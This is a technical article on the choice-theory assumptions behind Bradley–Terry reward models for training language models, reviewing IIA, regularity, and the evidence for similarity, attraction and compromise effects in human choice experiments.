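# Decoy, compromise and similarity effects in Bradley–Terry reward models

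## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model assume about choice?

A reward model is trained on preference data to give each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train language models when nobody can write down beforehand what makes a response good, such as its tone or the right amount of detail. Preference data record the choices of annotators, the people who compare, rank or rate responses. An annotator sees two or more responses to the same prompt and indicates which is better. Turning these choices into scores requires a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is a model for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

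In its standard extension to more than two options, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available. People's choices often don't follow this rule. Adding a near-duplicate, a clearly inferior option or an extreme option can change how people choose between the others. These changes are called the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, respectively. How much they matter for a reward model depends on what the Bradley–Terry model assumes and where that assumption enters language model training.

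### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. Then they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Current training also includes other stages, notably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference data mostly shape what Lambert calls style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

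Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of preference data in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One response recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reason and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. The annotator prefers the polite one, and the dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser.

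Annotators sometimes see more than two responses. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, they ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. A language model can also choose between responses in place of a human annotator. These AI judges are now common because human data is expensive.

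The reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. This layer turns the model's internal representation at the last token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The calculation uses no other response, so an answer to the student gets the same score whether it is compared with a rude answer or with three excellent ones.

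The Bradley–Terry model links these scores to choices. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero.

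To fit the model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average, over the dataset, of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

A pair adds 0.69 to the total loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. If many annotators judged the same pair and two thirds of them preferred a, the loss would be lowest when a led by log 2, about 0.69, because the predicted share would then equal the observed share. A fitted score gap is therefore an estimate of the log odds with which annotators choose.

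Reward-model datasets rarely repeat a pair, though. Each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate every score separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot arenas, where people vote between language models. One arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model's scores come from a regression on features of the text, so the score for one response depends largely on choices among other, similar responses.

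### Constant odds in larger choice sets

A choice set is the set of options in view when someone makes a choice, ranking or rating. For choice sets with more than two members the standard extension of Bradley–Terry is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the probability of choosing a from the choice set S is

P(a | S) = exp r(a) / Σ exp r(c), with the sum running over every c in S.

A ranking comes from repeating the choice: take the best option, remove it, take the best of what remains, and multiply the probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the resulting formula, which for K responses ranked y₁, y₂, …, y_K from best to worst is

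P(ranking) = Π exp r(yᵢ) / (exp r(yᵢ) + … + exp r(y_K)), with the product running over i from 1 to K.

With two options, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Some developers use it to fit their reward models to whole rankings; Lambert mentions the early Starling models as an example.

The assumption about choice follows in two lines:

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = [exp r(a) / Σ exp r(c)] / [exp r(b) / Σ exp r(c)]

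= exp(r(a) − r(b)).

The other members of S appear only in the sum, and the sum cancels.

Suppose the model scores three replies to the student: 1.79 for A, the polite one with a reason; 1.10 for B, a bare apology; and 0 for C, the advice to blame a busy schedule. The exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1.

| Choice set | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.667 | 0.333 | – | 2 to 1 |
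| A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2 to 1 |

When C is added, it takes a tenth of A's choices and a tenth of B's. With these scores, it would do so whether it resembled A, resembled B or was worse than both in every respect. Adding C doesn't change the probability of ranking A above B either. The order A, B, C has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the three orders that place A above B have a total probability of two thirds, the same as for the pair alone.

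Pairwise comparisons alone can violate the model's assumptions. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 6 to 1. No set of scores can fit a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Raheja and Pochhi count such cycles among the known violations. Cycles are a separate problem from context effects, since they can arise even when annotators never see more than two responses at once.

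In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce based a general theory of choice on constant odds. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in his sense, means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every choice set containing both. His choice axiom describes choosing in stages. The probability of picking A from the full set equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller set containing A, times the probability of picking A from that smaller set. In the example, the pick falls on A or B with probability 0.9, and A is picked from that pair with probability two thirds, which gives 0.6.

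In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) set out the equivalence between this axiom and constant odds, and restate Luce's main theorem. If every option has some chance of winning against every other, the axiom holds exactly when a fixed score for each option reproduces all the choice probabilities through the exponential formula above. A developer who gives each response one score and calculates choice probabilities with that formula has therefore assumed IIA. Accepting IIA and the condition about winning chances also leaves no other formula available.

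The proviso matters because finite scores give even an option that is worse in every respect some chance of winning, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider too restrictive. They prove that without the proviso, the axiom describes a chooser who first discards every option below the best and then picks among the tied leaders at constant odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name in voting theory, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two. The condition compares cases in which the options are the same but the voters' preferences differ.

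### Random utility and regularity

Data that violate IIA can still satisfy the weaker conditions of a fairly standard theory of choice. In a random utility model, each choice maximises a utility drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the choice set. The draws may represent one annotator's changing moods or differences between annotators. Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) defines it similarly, as a choice probability that decreases as the set grows.

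IIA in Luce's form is the strongest of these conditions and regularity the weakest. Any choice probabilities that follow the Plackett–Luce formula come from some random utility model, and any random utility model satisfies regularity. This is because, for any given draw of the utilities, an option a that ranks first in a set also ranks first in every subset that contains it. Adding options to a set can therefore lower the probability that a is chosen but cannot raise it.

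The step from the Plackett–Luce formula to random utility needs a construction. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, credit the result to Block and Marschak in 1960 and the best-known construction to Holman and Marley and to McFadden. Give each response the utility r(a) + ε(a), where the noise terms ε are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Response a wins at level u if its own utility is u and every rival's lies below u. Multiplying those probabilities collects all the scores into one sum, W = Σ exp r(c), and integrating over every level u gives

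P(a | S) = ∫ exp(r(a) − u) · exp(−W · exp(−u)) du.

Substituting t = exp(−u) turns this into exp r(a) times the integral of exp(−W·t) from zero to infinity. That integral is 1/W, so the result is exp r(a) / W, the Plackett–Luce formula. For two options, the same calculation gives the logistic function, because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution.

In Sun and colleagues' account, each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian biases give an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve instead of the logistic one. The two curves are very close for pairs, but with independent Gaussian biases,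 the odds between two options do not stay exactly constant when a third is added. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since an annotator whose bias favors one of two nearly identical answers will presumably favor the other as well.

Gul and colleagues also describe a case that fits random utility but breaks IIA. Airline r serves two destinations, airline s only the first and airline t only the second. A traveller is equally likely to want either destination and does not care about the airline. When offered only r and s, the traveller chooses r with probability 3/4, because they always take r to the second destination and take it half the time to the first. When offered all three airlines, the traveller chooses r with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Adding t therefore lowers the odds of r to s from 3:1 to 2:1. If the odds had stayed constant, r would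 have been chosen with probability 3/5. Regularity still holds, because adding t lowers the probability of r and leaves that of s at 1/4.

With three options, regularity and random utility exclude the same choice probabilities, but with four or more, choices can satisfy regularity and still violate random utility. Suppose a is chosen half the time from {a, b}, still half the time when either c or d is added, but only a quarter of the time when both are added. No addition raises a's share, so regularity holds. But if the utilities come from one fixed distribution, the first three probabilities imply that whenever a beats b it also beats c and d, so a should be chosen half the time from all four. Evidence against regularity is much more serious than evidence against IIA, because no change to the noise distribution can accommodate it.

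### From scores to a trained language model

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model answers prompt x with response y, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability in the starting model. Developers usually train the language model to maximise

average score under π − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of departing from the starting model. The penalty keeps the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and it preserves some variety in the answers. The policy (the standard term for the language model's rule for answering) that maximises this objective has an exact form:

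π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum for a real language model, so, as Zeng and colleagues explain, training only approximates the optimum. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The exponent contains the score gap divided by β, and β is often small. The scores of replies A and B above differ by log 2, which corresponds to two in three annotators preferring A. With β = 0.1, optimal training multiplies the starting odds of A to B by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing by β also amplifies errors in the gap. An error of 0.1, which would shift the predicted preference for an evenly matched pair by about 2.5 percentage points, changes the policy's odds by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 7.4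 at β = 0.05. Raheja and Pochhi note that with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

Some uses of a reward model, such as sampling several responses and keeping the one with the top score, require only that the model order the responses correctly. Sun and colleagues argue from such uses that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary, since any method that recovers the order would work. Under the penalised objective, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, so a distortion that preserves the order can still change how often the language model produces each response.

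Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same assumption, even though it fits the language model directly to the preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It rearranges the policy formula to express the score as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x) and inserts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels. The language model's own probabilities then supply the scores, and each response still has one fixed score.

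## What are the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, and which assumption does each break?

Suppose annotators compare answers to a technical question by accuracy and brevity, each rated from 0 to 10. Answer X is accurate but fairly long, while answer Y is short but less accurate because it leaves things out, so the choice depends on how much accuracy an annotator will give up for brevity. Adding a third answer can produce any of the three context effects, depending on how its ratings compare with those of X and Y.

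| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 5 | – |
| Y | 4 | 8 | – |
| Near-duplicate | 7.1 | 4.9 | Beside X and about as good |
| Inferior answer | 6 | 4 | Worse than X on both attributes, but more accurate than Y |
| Extreme answer | 10 | 2 | Beyond X, trading brevity for accuracy at the same rate |

The near-duplicate produces the similarity effect by taking share mainly from X, which lowers X's share relative to Y's. The inferior answer produces the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, in which X's share rises. X dominates this answer, meaning that X is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. Y does not dominate it, because Y is less accurate than it is. The extreme answer produces the compromise effect, in which X becomes the middle option on both attributes and gains share relative to Y. In the attraction and compromise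 effects, X is the target, Y the competitor and the added answer the decoy.

McCausland, in *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, calls the literature on these effects "rife with conflicting definitions". Some studies report X's share of all choices, while others report its relative share, meaning its share among people who chose either X or Y. A change in the relative share is enough to break IIA, but regularity fails only if X's share of all choices rises.

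Studies also differ in which choice sets they compare. Many compare the pair with a set of three. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, compares two sets of three instead. On that definition, attraction occurs when people choose X more often alongside a decoy inferior to X than alongside a decoy inferior to Y, and the reverse holds for Y. This design can test regularity even if nobody ever sees the pair alone. Write D for the decoy inferior to X and E for the decoy inferior to Y. Regularity requires

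P(X | X, Y, D) ≤ P(X | X, Y) and P(Y | X, Y, E) ≤ P(Y | X, Y).

The right-hand sides add up to 1, so the left-hand sides cannot add up to more than 1. If X gets 60% with its decoy and Y gets 60% with its own, at least one of them has a larger share than it had when only X and Y were offered.

### The similarity effect

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of near-duplicates in a 1960 review of Luce's book on choice. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote his example in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. A listener choosing a recording picks a Debussy quartet over Beethoven's eighth symphony with probability 3/5. The listener also picks the quartet with probability 3/5 over a second recording of the symphony by the same orchestra under another conductor, and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

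Constant odds give the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2, so the listener would choose Debussy from the full set with probability 3/7. The listener would then choose Beethoven 4/7 of the time, despite preferring Debussy to either Beethoven recording. Intuitively, Debussy should stay at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings should get 1/5 each. The odds of Debussy to the first Beethoven recording would then rise from 3:2 to 3:1, which breaks IIA. Regularity holds, because Debussy's probability stays the same and that of the first Beethoven recording falls from 2/5 to 1/5.

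A random utility model fits these numbers easily. Suppose the listener wants Debussy on three evenings in five and Beethoven on the other two. On half of the Beethoven evenings they slightly prefer one conductor, and on the other half they slightly prefer the other.

In a later version of Debreu's thought experiment, a commuter takes the train half the time and a blue bus half the time. When a red bus starts running on the same route, the commuter should still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. *Categorize and randomize* (Sudano, 2025) uses this example to introduce models that sort options into groups.

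The commuting version rules out more than the Plackett–Luce formula. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, describe a wider family of theories with a property called simple scalability. These theories give each option one fixed value, and its choice probability rises with that value and falls with its rivals' values. The train and the two buses tie in every pairwise choice, so they must have equal values, and any formula that treats equal values alike gives each a one-third chance of being chosen when all three are offered. Replacing the logistic function with another curve therefore doesn't help.

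The similarity effect is also incompatible with adding independent noise to each option's utility, according to a 1965 result by Luce and Patrick Suppes cited in Huber, Payne and Puto's *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). The utilities of similar options have to be correlated. Nested logit, a standard model in transport economics, correlates the noise within groups of similar options.

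The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different mechanism in 1972, called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its importance, and discards every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option remains. Features that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they can't eliminate anything.

Debreu's example shows how this works. Let the Debussy recording have features with a total weight of 3 and each Beethoven recording features with a total weight of 2. Of that 2, let c be the weight of the features that the Beethoven recordings share with each other. The probability of choosing Debussy from all three is

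3 / (3 + c + 2(2 − c)) = 3 / (7 − c).

If the Beethoven recordings share no features, c is 0 and the probability is Luce's 3/7. The probability approaches 3/5 as c approaches 2. The pairwise probabilities are the same for every value of c below 2, so pairwise choices among these three recordings cannot show how much the Beethoven recordings overlap.

Tversky tested elimination by aspects on a simple visual task, judging numbers of dots, and on harder choices between gambles and between college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, the model predicted the harder choices best, while a conventional model did better on the dots. This fits how elimination by aspects works, since it rules out options feature by feature, and dot patterns that differ only in number have few separate features.

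Similarity can also distort choices between two options. Rieskamp and colleagues report an experiment with three gambles of nearly equal expected value: a 29% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $17.50 and a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred the first to the second 59% of the time and the second to the third 72% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they should then prefer the first to the third 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. One explanation is that the second and third gambles offer similar chances of winning, so the difference in their payoffs stands out.

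These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Rieskamp and colleagues treat this condition as equivalent to IIA and describe IIA and regularity as logically independent. Their IIA is a weaker condition than Luce's constant odds, which do imply regularity.

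### The attraction effect

As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. The known counterexamples relied on special rules. In one, a woman in a small town doesn't want a hat that somebody else could also buy, so when the shop stocks a duplicate of one hat, she avoids it and becomes more likely to choose a different one.

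Huber and colleagues found violations without any such rule. They asked 153 business students to choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Some students saw a target and a competitor, and others also saw a decoy that the target dominated but the competitor did not. For example, the target beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers tried four positions for the decoy. The table gives each position for beer, with the target's average gain across the product categories.

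| Where the decoy was worse than the target | Beer decoy: price | Beer decoy: quality | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weak attribute | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Target's weak attribute, by more | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Both attributes | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Target's strong attribute | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points, not statistically significant |

One car's share of choices was 44% without a decoy and 66% with one. The target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. It rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy, so if the decoy had no effect, the target's share would have risen by chance in about half the comparisons, significantly fewer than 18.

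A second test gave a weaker result. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They had chosen the target 56% of the time with a decoy present, and they chose it 53% of the time without one. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found larger effects with 372 students. One choice was between a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer rated 75. The cheaper beer got 31% in the pair, 43% with a decoy that it dominated and 19% with a decoy that the other beer dominated. The more expensive beer got 77% with its own decoy. The two beers' shares with their own decoys add up to 120%, but regularity allows at most 100%. For a pair of cars, the total was 138%.

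Simonson also estimated the effect on a scale close to that of a reward model. He fitted a Plackett–Luce-type choice model in which an option's score could increase if it dominated another option in the set. Among students whose answers were confidential, dominance added 1.17 to the score, which multiplies the odds of choosing the option by about 3.2. Among students who expected to justify their choices in class, it added 1.61, which multiplies the odds by about 5.

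Each product in these studies was described by just two numbers. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, used real goods and catalogue descriptions. They told participants that some of them would receive $6, which they could trade for a pen. When the only pen on offer was an elegant Cross pen, 36% wanted it. When the researchers added an unattractive pen, 46% wanted the Cross pen and 2% wanted the other. The odds of choosing the Cross pen over the cash rose from 0.56 to 0.88. However, with groups of 106 and 115 people, the 10-point rise was only marginally significant, so this well-known result on its own is weak evidence against regularity.

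Their microwave experiment, with 60 people in each group, produced a larger change. When the choice was between a Panasonic oven at 35% off and a smaller Emerson oven with the same discount, 43% chose the Panasonic. Adding a larger Panasonic at only 10% off raised the first Panasonic's share to 60%, even though 13% chose the added oven. The first Panasonic was a much better deal than the added oven but did not dominate it, because the added oven was bigger.

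Simonson and Tversky also tested facial tissues and paper towels, which participants could inspect. Good towels got 63% of choices when poor towels were also offered, and good tissues got 42% when poor tissues were offered instead. These shares total 105%, above the 100% that regularity allows, but the excess is within sampling error for groups of about 110. The results therefore show a context effect but don't establish that regularity failed. The beer and car results are stronger evidence that it did.

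When the target's own share does rise, no random utility model can fit the data, however its utilities are correlated.

Fixed scores can also fail on pairwise data when one answer dominates another. Suppose annotators choose X over the inferior answer 99% of the time and split evenly between X and Y. Bradley–Terry gives X and Y equal scores and scores the inferior answer 4.6 lower, so it predicts that Y will also beat the inferior answer 99% of the time. But the inferior answer is more accurate than Y, and perhaps 30% of annotators would prefer it for that reason. Huber and colleagues make this argument for the limiting case in which nobody chooses the inferior answer over X. The score gap between those two would then have to be infinite, while the other two gaps stayed finite.

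### The compromise effect

Simonson tested the compromise effect partly by shifting the whole choice set along a range of options. He described five calculators, ordered so that each had more functions than the last but also a higher chance of defects. Each of three groups of 121 to 126 students saw a different set of three neighboring calculators.

| Calculator | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
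| 8 functions, 1% defects | 5% | – | – |
| 16 functions, 3% defects | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions, 5% defects | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% defects | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% defects | – | – | 24% |

People chose the 16-function calculator about as often as the 24-function one when the 16-function model was the middle option, but by only 26% to 45% when it was at the end. The odds between the two changed with the third option, so IIA fails. Regularity doesn't fail, because the two calculators' shares in the sets where each was in the middle, 48% and 45%, total 93%, which is within the 100% limit. Across five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

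When a new option turns an existing one into the middle option, the middle option can lose share and still gain relative to its original rival. Simonson pointed out that the new option takes some share from the middle one, and that this loss may be larger than the gain from being in the middle. He therefore predicted only a relative gain, and he placed some of the new options at a distance from the middle one to limit the loss.

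The best-known example is the camera study by Simonson and Tversky. One group of 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and each camera got 50%. Another group of 115 could also choose a model at $469.99, and the shares, from cheapest to most expensive, were 22%, 57% and 21%. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the middle camera's share rose from 50% to 72%, far more than sampling error would explain. Its share of all choices rose by only 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The study is therefore good evidence against IIA and weak evidence against regularity.

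If the middle camera's true share stayed at 50%, a random utility model could reproduce the result, but only with strange preferences. The expensive camera's buyers would all have to be people who would otherwise have bought the cheapest, so about a quarter of the population would rank the middle camera last. Simonson and Tversky argue that under plausible conditions, people who maximise a fixed utility should show the opposite pattern, in which a new extreme option reduces the middle option's share relatively more than the share of the option at the far end. They call this the betweenness inequality.

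Clearer evidence against regularity comes from an experiment in which the extreme option was shown but could not be chosen. Simonson asked people to choose between two calculator batteries. A 12-hour battery with a 2% chance of corrosion got 57%, and a 14-hour battery with a 4% chance got 43%. When the description also included a 16-hour battery with a 6% chance, marked as unavailable, the 14-hour battery's share rose to 60%. This breaks regularity if the choice set includes every option shown. If it includes only the available options, the set did not change, so a model based on those options cannot explain the difference.

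A middle option does not always gain share over the cheapest one when a more expensive option is added. Simonson and Tversky described two ordinary grades of gasoline and then added a premium one. When the middle grade cost $1.08 a gallon, adding the premium grade raised its share relative to the cheapest grade from 61% to about 70%. When the middle grade cost $1.14, its relative share fell from 42% to 32%. Similar experiments with computers gave the same pattern, although only some of the individual changes were statistically significant.

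The effect can also be lopsided. In a test with cassette players, 55% of people chose a mid-range Sony over a cheap Emerson. When a top Sony was also available, 48% chose the mid-range model, 43% the top model and only 9% the Emerson, so the mid-range Sony gained heavily on the Emerson. But adding the Emerson to the two Sonys gave the mid-range model only a small, statistically insignificant gain on the top model. Simonson and Tversky call this polarization and suggest that people avoid the lowest quality in a set more strongly than the highest price. Annotators might likewise avoid the least accurate answer but not mind the longest.

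### When a similar option helps and when it hurts

The similarity and attraction effects make opposite predictions about an added option that resembles X. Huber and colleagues explain the conflict by separating substitution, in which the added option takes choices mostly from options like it, from distortion, in which it changes how people choose between the original options. X's share rises if X gains more from Y through distortion than it loses through substitution.

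In the pen study, the cash lost 12 points when the unattractive pen was added. Ten went to the Cross pen and two to the added pen, so almost no one substituted the added pen for an existing option. In Debreu's example, the second Beethoven recording is as good as the first and takes half of its choices. Both added options resemble an existing one, but people have little reason to choose the unattractive pen.

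A slightly worse version of an answer can therefore act as a near-duplicate for annotators who miss the flaw and as a decoy for those who notice it. In a dataset with both cases, the two effects partly cancel, and Huber and colleagues warn that researchers who estimate the similarity effect from such data will underestimate it. From their own results, they speculate that decoys closer to the target help it more.

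The compromise effect also depends on distance. The near-duplicate of X in the opening example is slightly more accurate and slightly longer, which technically puts X in the middle. But X should gain little from this, and the near-duplicate should mainly take share from it. As the added answer moves further away, it competes less directly with X, and X becomes a recognisable compromise. Liu and Trueblood note in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* that recent studies have also found attraction and compromise decoys that reduced the target's share.

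A model can produce one of these effects without producing the others. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule that gives options credit for their rank on each attribute. With three options and equal attention to both attributes, first, second and third place earn credit in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. X and Y tie when they are the only options. Adding the inferior answer puts X first on accuracy and second on brevity, for 5 points, while Y is third on accuracy and first on brevity, for 4. Adding the extreme answer instead gives all three answers 4 points. The rule therefore produces an attraction effect but no compromise effect. A second rule in the same paper credits only first places. As long as the relevant attributes stay fixed, it satisfies regularity and so cannot produce an attraction effect.

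When regularity fails, an option's score has to depend on the set. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, write such a score as U(x, C), where C contains the other options. Simonson's bonus for dominance is a simple example. Without further restrictions, scores of this form can fit any choice data, because each option's score in each set can be set to the logarithm of its share there.

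| Effect | Added option | Strongest condition the data rule out | Smallest model class that can fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Near-duplicate of X, about as good | IIA | Random utility with correlated utilities |
| Attraction, with a rise in X's own share | Option that X dominates and Y does not | IIA and regularity | Set-dependent scores |
| Compromise, with only a relative gain for X | Extreme option beyond X | IIA | Random utility, if some people rank the middle option last |
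| Compromise, with a rise in X's own share | Extreme option beyond X | IIA and regularity | Set-dependent scores |

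## How reliable are the effects in people, and do they occur with text?

The attraction effect replicates fairly well when experimenters describe each option by two numbers. When people see, taste or read about the options instead, most experiments find no effect, and a few find the reverse. The compromise effect has replicated more reliably. AI responses have no numbered attributes, so the experiments with pictures and verbal descriptions are the closest guide to how annotators would choose.

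### The 2014 dispute over attraction

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reported 38 studies. The attraction effect was significant in four of five tests where numbers described every attribute, and in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. In the other 27 studies, people learned about at least one attribute without numbers, for example by seeing, tasting or touching it. None of these produced an attraction effect, and one produced a significant repulsion effect, in which the decoy lowers the target's share.

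The most informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. Some people saw the probabilities as numbers and others as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people saw the picture quality of televisions either as a rating or as a photo.

| Options | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
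|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first experiment | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, first experiment | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second experiment | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, second experiment | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Quality rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photo | 53% | 35% |

The gains with numerical descriptions are gains in the target's share of all choices, so they confirm that regularity can fail. The drop for televisions shown with photos was only marginally significant and did not recur in a larger online version with 4,033 people.

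One explanation is that numbers let people calculate how much of one attribute they give up to get more of another. Suppose three cars get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like good value. Nobody can do this calculation for the taste of a drink or the clarity of an explanation.

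Frederick and colleagues also repeated Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment with 518 people. When they added a worse pen, the share of people who chose the elegant pen fell slightly, from 33% to 30% in one version of the question and from 38% to 32% in another. The original result was already weak evidence, so the pen experiment now provides little support for the attraction effect. However, the choices in the repetition were hypothetical, whereas some of the original participants received what they chose.

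Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 product classes. Only 11 succeeded, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. With verbal descriptions or pictures, the success rate was no better than chance.

The researchers who first reported the effect replied the same year. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson argued that the effect naturally disappears when people have stronger reasons for choosing or are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. He added that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not appear to test the effect properly. Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the shredder experiment that Simonson offered as evidence. About 21% of people chose a $74.54 shredder over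 a cheaper, weaker one. That share rose to 36% when the set included a third shredder that cost more than the $74.54 model and shredded fewer pages. The experiment had 95 participants. If half of them saw each set, as the percentages suggest, the difference is only marginally significant and does little to settle the dispute.

Huber, Payne and Puto said the effect should weaken when people already strongly prefer one of the two original options, have trouble detecting dominance, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. This list follows the summary in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025).

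Some of Frederick and colleagues' decoys do violate these conditions. One was an earwax-flavored jelly bean, which many people presumably found repellent. The results for gambles shown as wheels are harder to explain this way. In a follow-up, people judged the two winning probabilities from the wheels almost perfectly on average, and in the two experiments in the table only one person who saw wheels chose the decoy. People seem to have noticed that the decoy was inferior, yet it didn't make them more likely to choose the target. Rath and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Trendl and others that used films, met all of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions, and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

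These failures rule out large effects more convincingly than small ones. Frederick and colleagues' 19 studies of realistic options had between 68 and 681 participants each. Near an even split, an experiment needs about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4 percentage points. Frederick and colleagues also tested whether the target gained share of all choices, while a reward model depends on the odds between the target and the competitor. Their reported percentages imply that the target gained relative to the competitor in six studies, lost in twelve and barely moved in one, so there is no sign that their stricter test missed an attraction effect.

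### Reviews and a map of decoy positions

In an older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, Heath and Chatterjee (1995) found violations of IIA throughout the experiments they combined, but violations of regularity only when the decoy favored the higher-quality brand. Nearly all the earlier experiments that Frederick and colleagues list described products with numbers, so this result is probably weak evidence about other formats.

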